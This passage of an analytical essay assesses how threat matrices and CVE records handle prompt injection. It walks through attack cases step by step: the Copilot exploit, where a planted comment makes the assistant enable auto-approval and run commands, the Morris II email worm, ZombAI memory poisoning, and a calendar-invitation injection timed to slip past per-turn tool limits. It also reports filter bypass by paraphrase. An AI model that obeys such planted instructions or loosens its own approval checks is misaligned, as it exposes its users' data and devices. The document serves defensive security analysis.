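Two of the defences change the prompt, either to mark which text the model should trust or to repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against one model that its developers had trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Of the four detectors, which are separate models that screen for attacks, the most resistant let 71% through.

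Both studies tested circuit breakers, a training method meant to stop harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues got past them on 52% of requests with 10,000 random variations. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with an attack that was adjusted based on its results. The comparison is rough because the teams set up their tests separately, though both used requests from the same collection.

This is strong evidence that a coverage map can mislead. The fixed and adaptive attacks belong in the same cells, so for the same product, one honest tester could colour a cell green and another could colour it red. However, the figures don't predict what an ordinary company will face. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They tested the defences in different ways and warn against ranking them by the results.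 They also think detectors are worth having because these stop some unsophisticated attacks.

Even the adaptive programs' success rates may understate the danger. On a selected set of cases that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while the people as a group succeeded in all of them.

### What recent system cards measure

Some developers now publish this kind of detail in system cards, the reports on a model's testing that accompany its release. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives two figures for each test: the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 has new results for Opus 5 as well. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test there were ten. These are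 the results for Opus 5 when it reasoned before answering:

| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, September, same type of attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker, with injection probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
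| Browser, September, no safeguards | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Browser, September, with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The computer-use result is a real example of a misleading average. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%, but all the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had carried a 0.54% risk, 200 attempts on each should have produced at least one success in about nine of them. The success rate in that one scenario was about 7.5%, so ten attempts would give an attacker a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who sees only the average might look for a general weakness, when it would be more useful to find out what is different about that scenario.

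In the July coding test the average was almost the same, 0.56%, but the successes were spread over 13 scenarios. Readers therefore learn much more from the average and the number of scenarios together than from either figure alone.

Gray Swan's stronger attacker, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the success rate on the same 40 coding scenarios from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect the material a model reads and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The probes cut the rate to about a fifth, but the attacker still broke every scenario within its 200 attempts. They help a great deal against an attacker who gets one attempt per victim but much less against one who can keep trying, so whether they "cover" prompt injection depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

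The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% between July and September has a different explanation. The September tests included a safeguard that passes a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, when it detects possible misuse for hacking. The older model answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, and it is easier to fool with an injection. Sonnet 5, which had no such fallbacks, scored about the same in both months. The safeguard against misuse thus seems to have made the system more vulnerable to injection, and colouring each cell of a matrix separately would not reveal this effect.

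The choice of attacks affects the success rate even when the attacks don't adapt. In the July card, Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of being broken within 15 attempts on a benchmark of attacks submitted to Gray Swan's competitions. In September, with nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and the fallback switched on, the figure was 4.8%. Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The July card also gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which attackers broke 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15. If each attempt had independently had a 3.1% chance of success, the figure for 15 would have been about 38%, so here too the risk was probably concentrated in some scenarios.

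A test in which every attack fails also doesn't show that the success rate is zero. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded in the browser test with auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on the model's actions. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.27% chance of success, all 1,100 would fail about 5% of the time, so the true rate for attacks like these is probably below 0.27%. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to auto mode. Similarly, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, was encouraged by 6,000 failed attempts to inject an AI assistant but saw no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. He still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

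Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. As a stress-test result, the 90.93% therefore doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

Figures like these also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about two months after the September card. If MITRE put a success rate in an ATLAS cell, it would have to specify the model, safeguards and attacker, and then keep replacing the rate.

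### How rewording undid a filter's coverage

The studies discussed so far measured attacks, but Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, asked which defence deals with which category of attack. A coverage map is meant to answer the same question. The categories came from the Top 10 list for language-model applications from OWASP, a community organisation for software security. They are broader than ATLAS techniques, but the problem is the same.

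Maiorano built four small programs that imitate a chatbot. The first had no defences. The second had a filter that refused any message matching one of eight known patterns. The third had only limits on use, including a maximum of five requests per second. The fourth had the filter and the limits, plus a login for its tools and a step that removes passwords and personal data. Maiorano then ran 17 test attacks on each program and counted the signs of weakness.

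The filter seemed to work perfectly for two categories. On the undefended program, the tests found 12 signs of prompt injection or jailbreaking and three of system prompt leakage, where a chatbot reveals its developer's instructions. With the filter, they found none, so a team using these results would colour both categories green.

Maiorano next tried a larger set of 60 attacks, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, write five paraphrases of each. The filter did much worse:

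| Category | Original attacks blocked | Paraphrased attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The filter lost most of its apparent coverage before any paraphrasing. It stopped all eight of the original tests in these two categories but only six of the 28 in the larger set. It always gives the same result for the same message, so the 20% is the share of this collection that it stops, and the figure would be different for another collection.

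In an early run, the limits on use appeared to block 98% to 100% of the attacks, but only because the test program was sending messages faster than the limit allowed. When Maiorano slowed the program down, the limits blocked none. They had also seemed to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information, because the program reached the limit before it got to the step where the leak would occur, but an attacker who sent messages more slowly could have reached that step.

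The study shows that this filter is weak, but it is less informative about real products because the four programs mostly repeat what they receive and have no training that might lead them to refuse. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 4 of 20 runs from 8% to 42%. All the paraphrases came from one model, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 for whether they kept the original intent. Some may have been harmless, in which case the filter was right to let them through.

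Maiorano put the real Gemini model behind the full set of defences and got the same blocking rates. This is weak evidence that Gemini's own training added nothing, because the test counted an attack as blocked only if the reply contained a fixed refusal phrase or an error code. It could have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. Maiorano accepts that measuring the model's own contribution would require a test without the filter.

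### Password guessing and the maturity grade

Supporters of the matrix can reply that ordinary intrusions depend on chance too. Password guesses and phishing emails usually fail, yet ATT&CK has had entries for both for years, and security teams find them useful even though neither entry includes a success rate. Nasr and colleagues themselves mention password cracking as an attack that amounts to a search. If depending on chance disqualified a technique, much of ATT&CK would have to be removed too.

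This reply works when analysts use the matrix to name attacks, since they can report that someone guessed a password or injected a prompt without knowing the odds. It is less convincing for coverage maps, because a defender can usually calculate the odds of guessing a password, but nobody can calculate the odds of a successful attack on a language model from its design. If a system uses random six-digit codes and locks an account after ten wrong guesses, an intruder who makes ten different guesses has a ten-in-a-million chance of getting in, and the defender can reduce that by adding a digit. For a language model, testers have to measure the odds, and a better attacker may raise them from 3% to 91%.

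Limits on the number of attempts also work less well against indirect injection. A provider can suspend a user who sends thousands of attempted jailbreaks, but an attacker using indirect injection can send one email to each of 1,000 companies, so that each company sees only one attempt. Intruders similarly try one common password on many accounts. At the 0.1% rate measured for a single attempt on Fable 5.1, the attacker could expect one success on average from the 1,000 emails. Successes would probably cluster, since an email that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on others.

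Supporters can also point to ATLAS's Technique Maturity field, whose grades run from Feasible (shown to work in research) to Realized (used in a real incident). Cunningham and Dotter write that the Secure AI team has added a filter to the ATLAS website so that users can sort techniques by grade and decide which threats to deal with first.

The grade does help with that decision, because a company with time to test five techniques could reasonably start with those that criminals have already used. A success rate wouldn't show which ones those are, since an attack that works nine times out of ten in a laboratory may not interest criminals.

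But the grade can't replace a success rate. By MITRE's definitions, an attack that worked once in 10,000 attempts is Realized if that success was part of a real incident, while an attack that works 95% of the time is only Feasible if nobody has tried it outside research. The grade also applies to the technique as a whole, so it is the same whether a company's assistant has strong safeguards or none. It depends on past events, so better defences are no reason to lower it.

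The objection therefore applies more to the coloured map than to the matrix itself. ATT&CK's designers had warned against treating their table as a checklist, since one technique can include many procedures. With AI models, the same procedure can also give different results on different days. Some methods attach probabilities to tactics, but even a short note beside the cell would be an improvement. The manufacturer might write that, with the filter on, an adaptive attacker allowed 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in three of 40 mailbox scenarios, and add the model's version and the date. It could then repeat the test after each update to see whether that number had changed.

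## The objection that there is no single flaw to patch

Critics point out that attacks on AI models rarely end the way security teams expect, with the maker repairing a defect, customers installing the new version, and a test confirming that the old attack no longer works. Most prompt injections don't depend on a faulty line of code, so an analyst can find the right technique in ATLAS and still have nothing to repair.

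### How developers cured SQL injection

SQL is the language in which many programs send commands to a database. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up orders by surname, and its program pastes whatever they type between the quotation marks of a command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Jones'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a surname. The first quotation mark ends the surname early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, every order meets the condition, and the shop sends the attacker all of them.

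A parameterised query fixes this. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before it uses the surname, so it treats anything the attacker enters as a name. If he enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that surname and finds nobody.

Security teams have built their routines around defects of this kind. A CVE record lists the affected versions of a product, so a team can find and replace them. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server. Without attacking the server, the scanner can look up that this version is vulnerable to CVE-2017-9788 and needs an update.

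Spring and colleagues also distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the code in place but reduces the harm, for instance by filtering the traffic that reaches it. In ordinary security work, teams use both, but when they mitigate a software flaw they can usually hope for a fix later.

### Why prompt injection has no equivalent cure

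In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to expect the same fix for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote that many experienced security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it looks like a problem they already know how to solve.

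His example is a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score each candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line of text in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. As with the shop's database, the system treats data as an instruction.

But the developer can't send the CV through a separate channel, because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. The developer can put a label around the CV to mark it as data, but the label is only more text. Training can teach the model to give less weight to instructions inside the label, which makes it less likely to follow them, whereas a database cannot run a parameter as a command.

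David C argues that the main defences against prompt injection share a limit. Detecting injections, training models to put the developer's instructions first, and marking which text is data all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make. He concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. His argument is about how current models work, and it doesn't rule out a different kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart.

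David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that has more authority than the person who tricks it. In the earlier example, the stranger who posed as a supplier couldn't read the customer database, but the manufacturer's assistant could, and it used that access on his behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't reliably tell, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

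He therefore advises limiting what a confused model can do. He recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the manufacturer's assistant couldn't search the customer database or send email while summarising a stranger's message. The hidden instruction might still fool the assistant, but it couldn't leak the customer list. The rule would be enforced by ordinary software, which developers can patch and test.

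### The NIST proof

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that establishes less than the agency says it does. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner has a policy Π that blocks certain prompts. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding some harmless words at the front. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker C, which takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. His main theorem is that for any such checker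 there is a true statement T for which

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

In other words, some true statement is beyond the checker's ability to verify. The argument adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
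2. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. This program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of other code. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n.
4. If the program ever output a prompt x, a program shorter than n would have output x, and the statement that the checker had just verified would be false. The checker therefore never verifies any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

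The statements that defeat the checker are about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or would get past a filter. Every prompt in the argument comes from the set that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but he doesn't show how this follows.

The theorem applies even to a guardrail that refuses every message, which no prompt can get past, so it does not prove the broader claim. Such a guardrail would be useless. To rule it out, a proof of the broader claim would need an assumption about which prompts a useful system has to answer, and the theorem includes no such assumption.

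Vassilev also proves a version for real systems, which can only read a limited amount of text at once. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, though far too large to test, so a perfect filter could exist in principle as a list of every prompt with its correct verdict. Nobody could ever compile that list, so the obstacle for real systems is the amount of work required rather than a logical impossibility.

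Neither version gives a success rate or, as Vassilev notes, a method for finding a prompt that works. His less formal argument, that guardrails have to interpret language and language is ambiguous, is more persuasive. For example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they tested, which is also better evidence for the broad claim than the theorem is.

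NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev's aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

### What the Copilot patch fixed

Vendors do sometimes patch a prompt injection. One example is CVE-2025-53773, a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers that works inside code editors such as Microsoft's VS Code. An attacker could use a planted instruction to run commands on the programmer's computer.

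Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, an account by one of the people who found the problem, explains how it worked. Copilot normally asked the programmer before it ran a command, but it could write to files in the project folder without asking. One of those files held the editor's settings, including an experimental option that turned off all requests for approval. The attack took advantage of this:

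1. The attacker plants an instruction somewhere Copilot will read it, such as a comment in a source code file.
2. The programmer asks Copilot about the file, and Copilot follows the instruction.
3. Copilot adds the line `"chat.tools.autoApprove": true` to the settings file, which takes effect immediately.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command without asking anyone.

The demonstration opened the computer's calculator, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything. Another demonstration had Copilot download malware that connected the machine to a remote server.

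Embrace The Red reported the attack on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, and it released a fix in August. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) looks like the record of any other software flaw. It classifies the problem as command injection, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, and lists the affected versions of Visual Studio 2022 as 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. Customers can therefore fix the flaw by installing an update.

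The attack needed two weaknesses. Copilot could be made to follow an instruction in a file, and it could change its own permissions. The second weakness was an ordinary design mistake. A tester can ask Copilot to change the setting and see whether the editor asks for approval, and the result shouldn't depend on how the request is worded. The CVE record doesn't describe Microsoft's fix, but Embrace The Red recommended that a person approve any change to a file.

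No update to the editor stops the model from treating a planted instruction as genuine, and newer models, though harder to trick, have the same weakness. The Stack reports that when Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot Chat with different models, Claude Sonnet 4 was the hardest to trick, but he could still do it reliably. He concluded that users needed to watch carefully what the model did.

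Embrace The Red also found other files that Copilot could change to similar effect. One listed tasks for the editor to run. Changing others could connect Copilot to a malicious outside tool or alter the permissions of a different AI agent in the same project. Developers can patch each of these routes separately, but an attacker who finds another can start from the same planted instruction, and an analyst would still label that step indirect prompt injection.

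### CVE numbers for learned models

The Copilot case was simple to record because a company owned the product and could ship a new version. In 2020, Spring and colleagues had asked what would happen if the flaw was in the learning method itself. Their test case was the machine-learning vulnerability note from their own organisation, CERT. The note concerned misclassification by models trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors.

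They concluded from the CVE rules of the time that the problem seemed to qualify for a CVE number. The rules gave each vulnerable product its own number if there was a safe way to use the underlying method, and a single shared number if there wasn't. For example, computer arithmetic with decimal fractions has well-known errors, but programmers know how to handle them safely, so each program that mishandles them gets its own number. Nobody knew a safe way to train a model by gradient descent, so one number would have covered every model trained that way.

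Several of the CERT analysts disliked this result. For practical reasons, they would have preferred to put the problem in CWE, MITRE's list of general types of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody would be responsible for fixing it. Some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require their staff to fix anything with a CVE number promptly, but the only known remedy was to add other defences around the model.

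The severity score was also a problem. Scorers have to assume a reasonable worst case, and gradient descent might train models for anything from a photo album to a self-driving car, so the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scale was at fault.

They then tried giving CVE numbers to individual models. Researchers had printed a pattern on a T-shirt that made its wearer invisible to two widely used person detectors. A CVE for those detectors could at least come with specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to fake than a printed one. But all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences, so every new model would be released with an open CVE.

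A flaw in a model can receive a CVE. Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner, received CVE-2019-8760, and Apple said it fixed the flaw by improving the machine-learning models. Apple controlled both the models and the phones, so it could send everyone the improved version.

The current rules allow AI vulnerabilities to receive CVE numbers but don't resolve the problem. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid the organisations that assign numbers from basing their decisions solely on the type of technology, and name AI as an example. Under the rules, a vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix exists, but getting past a detection method that is "inherently imperfect" shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. A new wording that gets past a prompt filter would probably fall under this exception,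 unless the filter was fundamentally ineffective or had a specific bug.

Developers can still use a language model fairly safely if they keep it away from private data and powerful tools. That is a reason to give separate CVE numbers to the applications that don't, which is roughly what happens. For example, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists CVE-2024-3303 for GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private discussion, and GitLab released fixed versions.

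That page takes its title from the CWE entry for prompt injection, so MITRE now has the kind of category that the CERT analysts wanted in 2020. The copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, says that the model often can't distinguish malicious instructions from others.

Specialists have also moved towards assigning CVEs to applications. The October minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook by its AI working group, which found that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE should help users identify and repair a particular weakness. Assigning one to a model because it is open to adversarial prompts only repeats what is true of all models. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a deliberately poisoned model,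 because users can identify that particular file and stop using it.

NVIDIA makes its own comparison with SQL injection, which seems at first to contradict the NCSC's. It points out that in an SQL injection the database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passes on a bad query. It likewise holds the application responsible if an attacker can misuse a model. This is a reasonable way to decide who should act, but developers of AI applications have no fix as dependable as the parameterised queries that programmers use to prevent SQL injection. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it benefits from a rule that assigns the flaws to someone else's software.

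OpenAI's policy on assigning CVEs (2025) goes further, excluding jailbreaks and other ways around its content rules, which the company asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVEs to problems on its own servers, since customers don't have to install anything. Both choices make sense for a list that tells people what to update, but someone who searches the CVE list for attacks on ChatGPT will miss many of them.

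### Phishing has no patch either

The strongest reply to the objection is that ATT&CK records what intruders do, not flaws, and much of what they do requires no defect in any product. In a phishing attack, for example, a forged email might convince an accounts clerk to give away her password. No patch can ensure that employees never believe a forged email, but no one suggests removing phishing from ATT&CK.

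Even when intruders exploit a defect, the technique they used stays in the matrix after the defect is patched. Once the online shop repairs its search form, a scanner should stop reporting that form, but the matrix keeps Exploit Public-Facing Application, the technique that includes SQL injection, because intruders will try it on other sites. Likewise, the Copilot patch gave no reason to change the ATLAS entry for prompt injection.

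The objection is therefore much more serious for vulnerability lists than for matrices. A CVE loses most of its use without an owner, an affected version or a likely fix, while a technique in a matrix needs none of these. ATLAS can fill some of the gap, since an analyst can record a ChatGPT jailbreak under LLM Jailbreak even though OpenAI's policy gives it no CVE.

Defenses against phishing also suggest how to protect a system that attackers can fool. Companies filter email and train their staff to make deception less likely to succeed. Some also issue security keys, small devices that complete a login only at the genuine website's address. A clerk with such a key may still type her password into a forged page, but the password alone won't let the intruder in. Reducing a model's privileges, as the NCSC advises, similarly limits what an attacker can gain when a deception succeeds.

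The comparison has limits. A suspicious clerk can telephone the IT department, and her colleagues may notice a forgery that she missed. By contrast, thousands of companies may use copies of the same model, and an email that fools one copy is likely to fool the others. But a developer who improves the model can update all the copies at once, which a training course cannot do for employees.

### Mitigations that look like cures

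This reply doesn't answer the whole objection. A reader used to software patches may assume that the mitigations listed in ATLAS fully prevent the attacks they address. The mitigation called Generative AI Guidelines, for example, may make a model obey a planted instruction less often, but the list doesn't show how much less often, or whether an attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly.

The problem isn't unique to AI. ATT&CK lists both software updates and user training as mitigations, although only the first can remove a flaw. Security staff know this from experience, but they have had much less time to learn which defences for language models are dependable. David C warns them about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

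The manufacturer could make the difference visible by writing down what each measure leaves open:

| Measure | What it does | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the assistant to ignore requests inside emails | Makes it less likely to obey them | Try other wordings until one works |
| Block emails that contain known attack phrases | Stops copies of old attacks | Paraphrase |
| Remove access to customer data and outgoing email while the assistant reads outside mail | Prevents a planted instruction from sending the list | Make the assistant give a false summary |
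| Have an employee approve each outgoing email | Gives a person the chance to stop a leak | Hope that she approves without reading |
| Record the assistant's failed attempts to use its tools | May reveal an attacker who is still practising | Succeed before anyone responds |

Removing access comes closest to a patch, because a tester can confirm that the assistant cannot reach the customer list or send an email, and the result won't depend on how an attacker words his message. It also has the clearest drawback, since the assistant can no longer look up a customer's order while it reads that customer's complaint. If the manufacturer decides to keep this feature, it has to rely on the less certain measures and test them again whenever the model changes, which the team would have no reason to do if the entry were marked only "mitigated".

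## The objection that attacks on models have no stages

Removing the assistant's access to customer data works because, in the attack on the manufacturer, the assistant still had to find the customer list and send it after accepting the stranger's instruction. Critics object that many attacks on models have no such later step to block. In these attacks, a single input gets the attacker in, defeats the defence and produces the result, so a matrix that lists these in separate columns implies a sequence that didn't happen.

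### One input in several columns

A criminal might change a few bytes in a malicious file so that an AI virus scanner labels it safe. ATLAS would class giving the scanner the file as AI Model Access and the wrong verdict as Defense Evasion. That verdict is also all the criminal wanted from the model. Both tactics describe one event that lasts a fraction of a second.

A direct jailbreak is similar. A chatbot customer rewords a request for weapon-making instructions, and the model answers. He already has access, and the message that gets past the model's refusals is also the request. An analyst could mark three or four columns for this exchange, but a defender has no chance to intervene between them.

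ATT&CK's columns are unordered tags, so one event can be tagged with several of them. But a company that reads the columns as layers of defence, and has one control in each of four columns, may believe that an attacker has to defeat the controls one after another, when a single well-worded message could defeat all four.

Supporters can reply that the critics leave out the preparation for the attack. The criminal first had to find out which bytes to change, perhaps by training a stand-in for the scanner, and ATLAS puts that work in its AI Attack Staging column. Some preparation also leaves traces. MITRE describes attackers who email an organisation's service addresses and study the replies for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox. If an organisation hosts its own models for download, its records may show who downloaded them.

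This answers the critics only in part. Much of the staging happens on the attacker's own computer, where the defender can neither see nor block it, so treating it as a stage is of little use to the defender. A jailbreaker can also skip staging by copying a prompt that someone else wrote.

### What a stage is worth

Suppose an intruder has to get through four stages. His chance of completing the attack is

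p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₁ is his chance of passing the first stage and each later p is his chance of passing that stage once he has passed the ones before it. If every p is 50%, he succeeds about 6% of the time.

The later chances are often much higher in an attack on a language model, because the same text drives every step. Once a model has accepted an instruction to find a list, attach it and send it, the model will probably do all three. If acceptance has a 50% chance and everything else follows from it, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, however many stages an analyst writes down. Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes:

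| Chance of passing each later stage | Chance of completing all four | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 16 |
| 70% | 17% | 6 |
| 90% | 36% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent. The number of attempts matters because defenders can learn from failed ones, as Hutchins and colleagues recommended. An intruder who needs 16 attempts on average gives defenders 15 failures to study, compared with one failure from an intruder who needs two.

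Stages also give defenders more chances to notice an attack. If they have a 20% chance of noticing each stage, and the chances are independent, they will notice 59% of four-stage attacks. They may then stop the intruder before he reaches the data. With a jailbreak they have only one 20% chance, and by the time they notice, the user may already have his answer.

Adding a defence as a fifth independent stage, which the intruder has a 50% chance of passing, would halve the intruder's overall chance of success from 6% to 3%. But if the new defence is another instruction telling the model to ignore commands in emails, text that overcomes the first instruction may well overcome the second too, so the second could add almost no protection.

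### The promptware kill chain

The most detailed argument that attacks on AI systems do have stages comes from Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They use "promptware" for any input that exploits a language model to cause malicious activity through the permissions of the application around it. In their view, prompt injection is only the first of seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the material the model is reading.
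2. Privilege escalation: the text overcomes the model's refusals or some other restriction.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model report which files, tools and databases it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later conversations, for instance in an email archive or the assistant's saved memory.
5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
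6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what he wanted, such as data or money.

Reconnaissance came first in the 2011 kill chain. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt put it after access because the attacker may not know where his text will end up. A prompt hidden on a web page might reach a browser assistant or a programming tool. The prompt can instruct the model to inspect its environment and choose the next step based on what it finds. This is still rare, and only one of their 36 cases includes it. In most of the others, the attacker had designed the steps for a known product. That takes research before the attack, as in the 2011 kill chain, but none of their seven stages covers it.

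The promptware kill chain allows stages to merge or be skipped. Reconnaissance and command and control are optional, and persistence is necessary only for command and control. If the planted instruction is one the model would follow anyway, access alone is enough. The promptware chain is therefore a much weaker claim than the original kill chain, because blocking one stage may not stop the attack. For example, a defender who prevents persistence may still lose data on the first day.

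Some of the later stages do have their own odds of success. In 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spreads between email assistants. The attacker sends an email containing a prompt that instructs the model to copy the prompt into its output. When the victim later asks his assistant to draft a message, the software retrieves related emails as background. If it retrieves the attacker's email, the model may copy the prompt into the draft, and the next recipient's assistant can pass it on in the same way. The software chooses emails by similarity and tends to pick recent ones, so an old copy gradually stops being retrieved. Each new infection requires the software to retrieve the email and the model to follow the prompt, and a defender can try to make either less likely.

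Command and control also gives the defender something to block. In an October 2024 demonstration called ZombAI, a web page caused ChatGPT to save a false memory. At the start of each new conversation, the memory made ChatGPT open a page on GitHub and follow whatever instruction the attacker had posted there. If GitHub deleted those pages, the attacker could no longer send instructions that way, even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

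### A calendar invitation that starts a video call

One of the longer attacks in the collection first appeared in Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!* They carried out 14 attacks on Google assistants that run on its Gemini models, using only their own accounts. In some of them, the assistant opened the windows of an apartment or switched on its boiler. The one that Nassi, Schneier and Brodt take apart uses a meeting invitation to spy on someone:

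1. The attacker sends the victim a Google Calendar invitation. Its title contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The victim asks the assistant about his meetings, and it reads the title along with the rest of his calendar.
3. The title tells the model that its job is now to open links. It should wait until the user types "thank you" or "great", and then open a certain Zoom address.
4. The victim thanks the assistant. It opens the link, Zoom starts on his phone, and his video goes to the attacker.

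The wait in the third step is meant to get around a limit that some developers place on what an assistant may do in the same turn in which it reads untrusted material. When the victim says thank you, a new turn has begun, and the limit may no longer apply.

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt find five of their seven stages here. The measures in the last column are examples of what might work at each one:

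| Stage | What happens | What might stop the attack there |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The title enters the model's context | A filter for planted instructions |
| Privilege escalation | The model takes on the role of opening links | Training, or a tool limit that lasts for the whole conversation |
| Persistence | The invitation stays in the calendar | Deleting invitations from strangers |
| Lateral movement | The assistant launches Zoom | Asking the user before opening another app |
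| Actions on objective | The victim's video goes to the attacker | Keeping the camera off until the user turns it on |

A sceptic could shorten this list. The attacker does nothing to achieve persistence, because an invitation stays in a calendar anyway. Launching Zoom is hard to separate from the spying it makes possible. The privilege escalation is uncertain too, since the paper describes it as the delayed use of a tool in its table of cases, but as persuading the model to adopt a new role in its appendix. On a strict reading, the attack has two stages: the model accepts an instruction and then carries it out.

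But the last column doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google responded with better detection of injections, stricter handling of links, and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. Detection works only if a classifier recognises the injection. The other two measures can work even after the model has followed an injected instruction, because ordinary software can check a link or display a question whatever the calendar entry said. A user may still confirm without thinking, but that is a separate failure with its own probability.

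Nassi, Cohen and Yair also rated the danger, using a method they adapted from a car security standard. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Neither result measures how often the attacks work. Their likelihood score is the average of six ratings, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim has to do. An attack that needs only a laptop, an email address and an ordinary question from the victim will score high even if the model usually ignores the planted text.

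### Recounting the 36 cases

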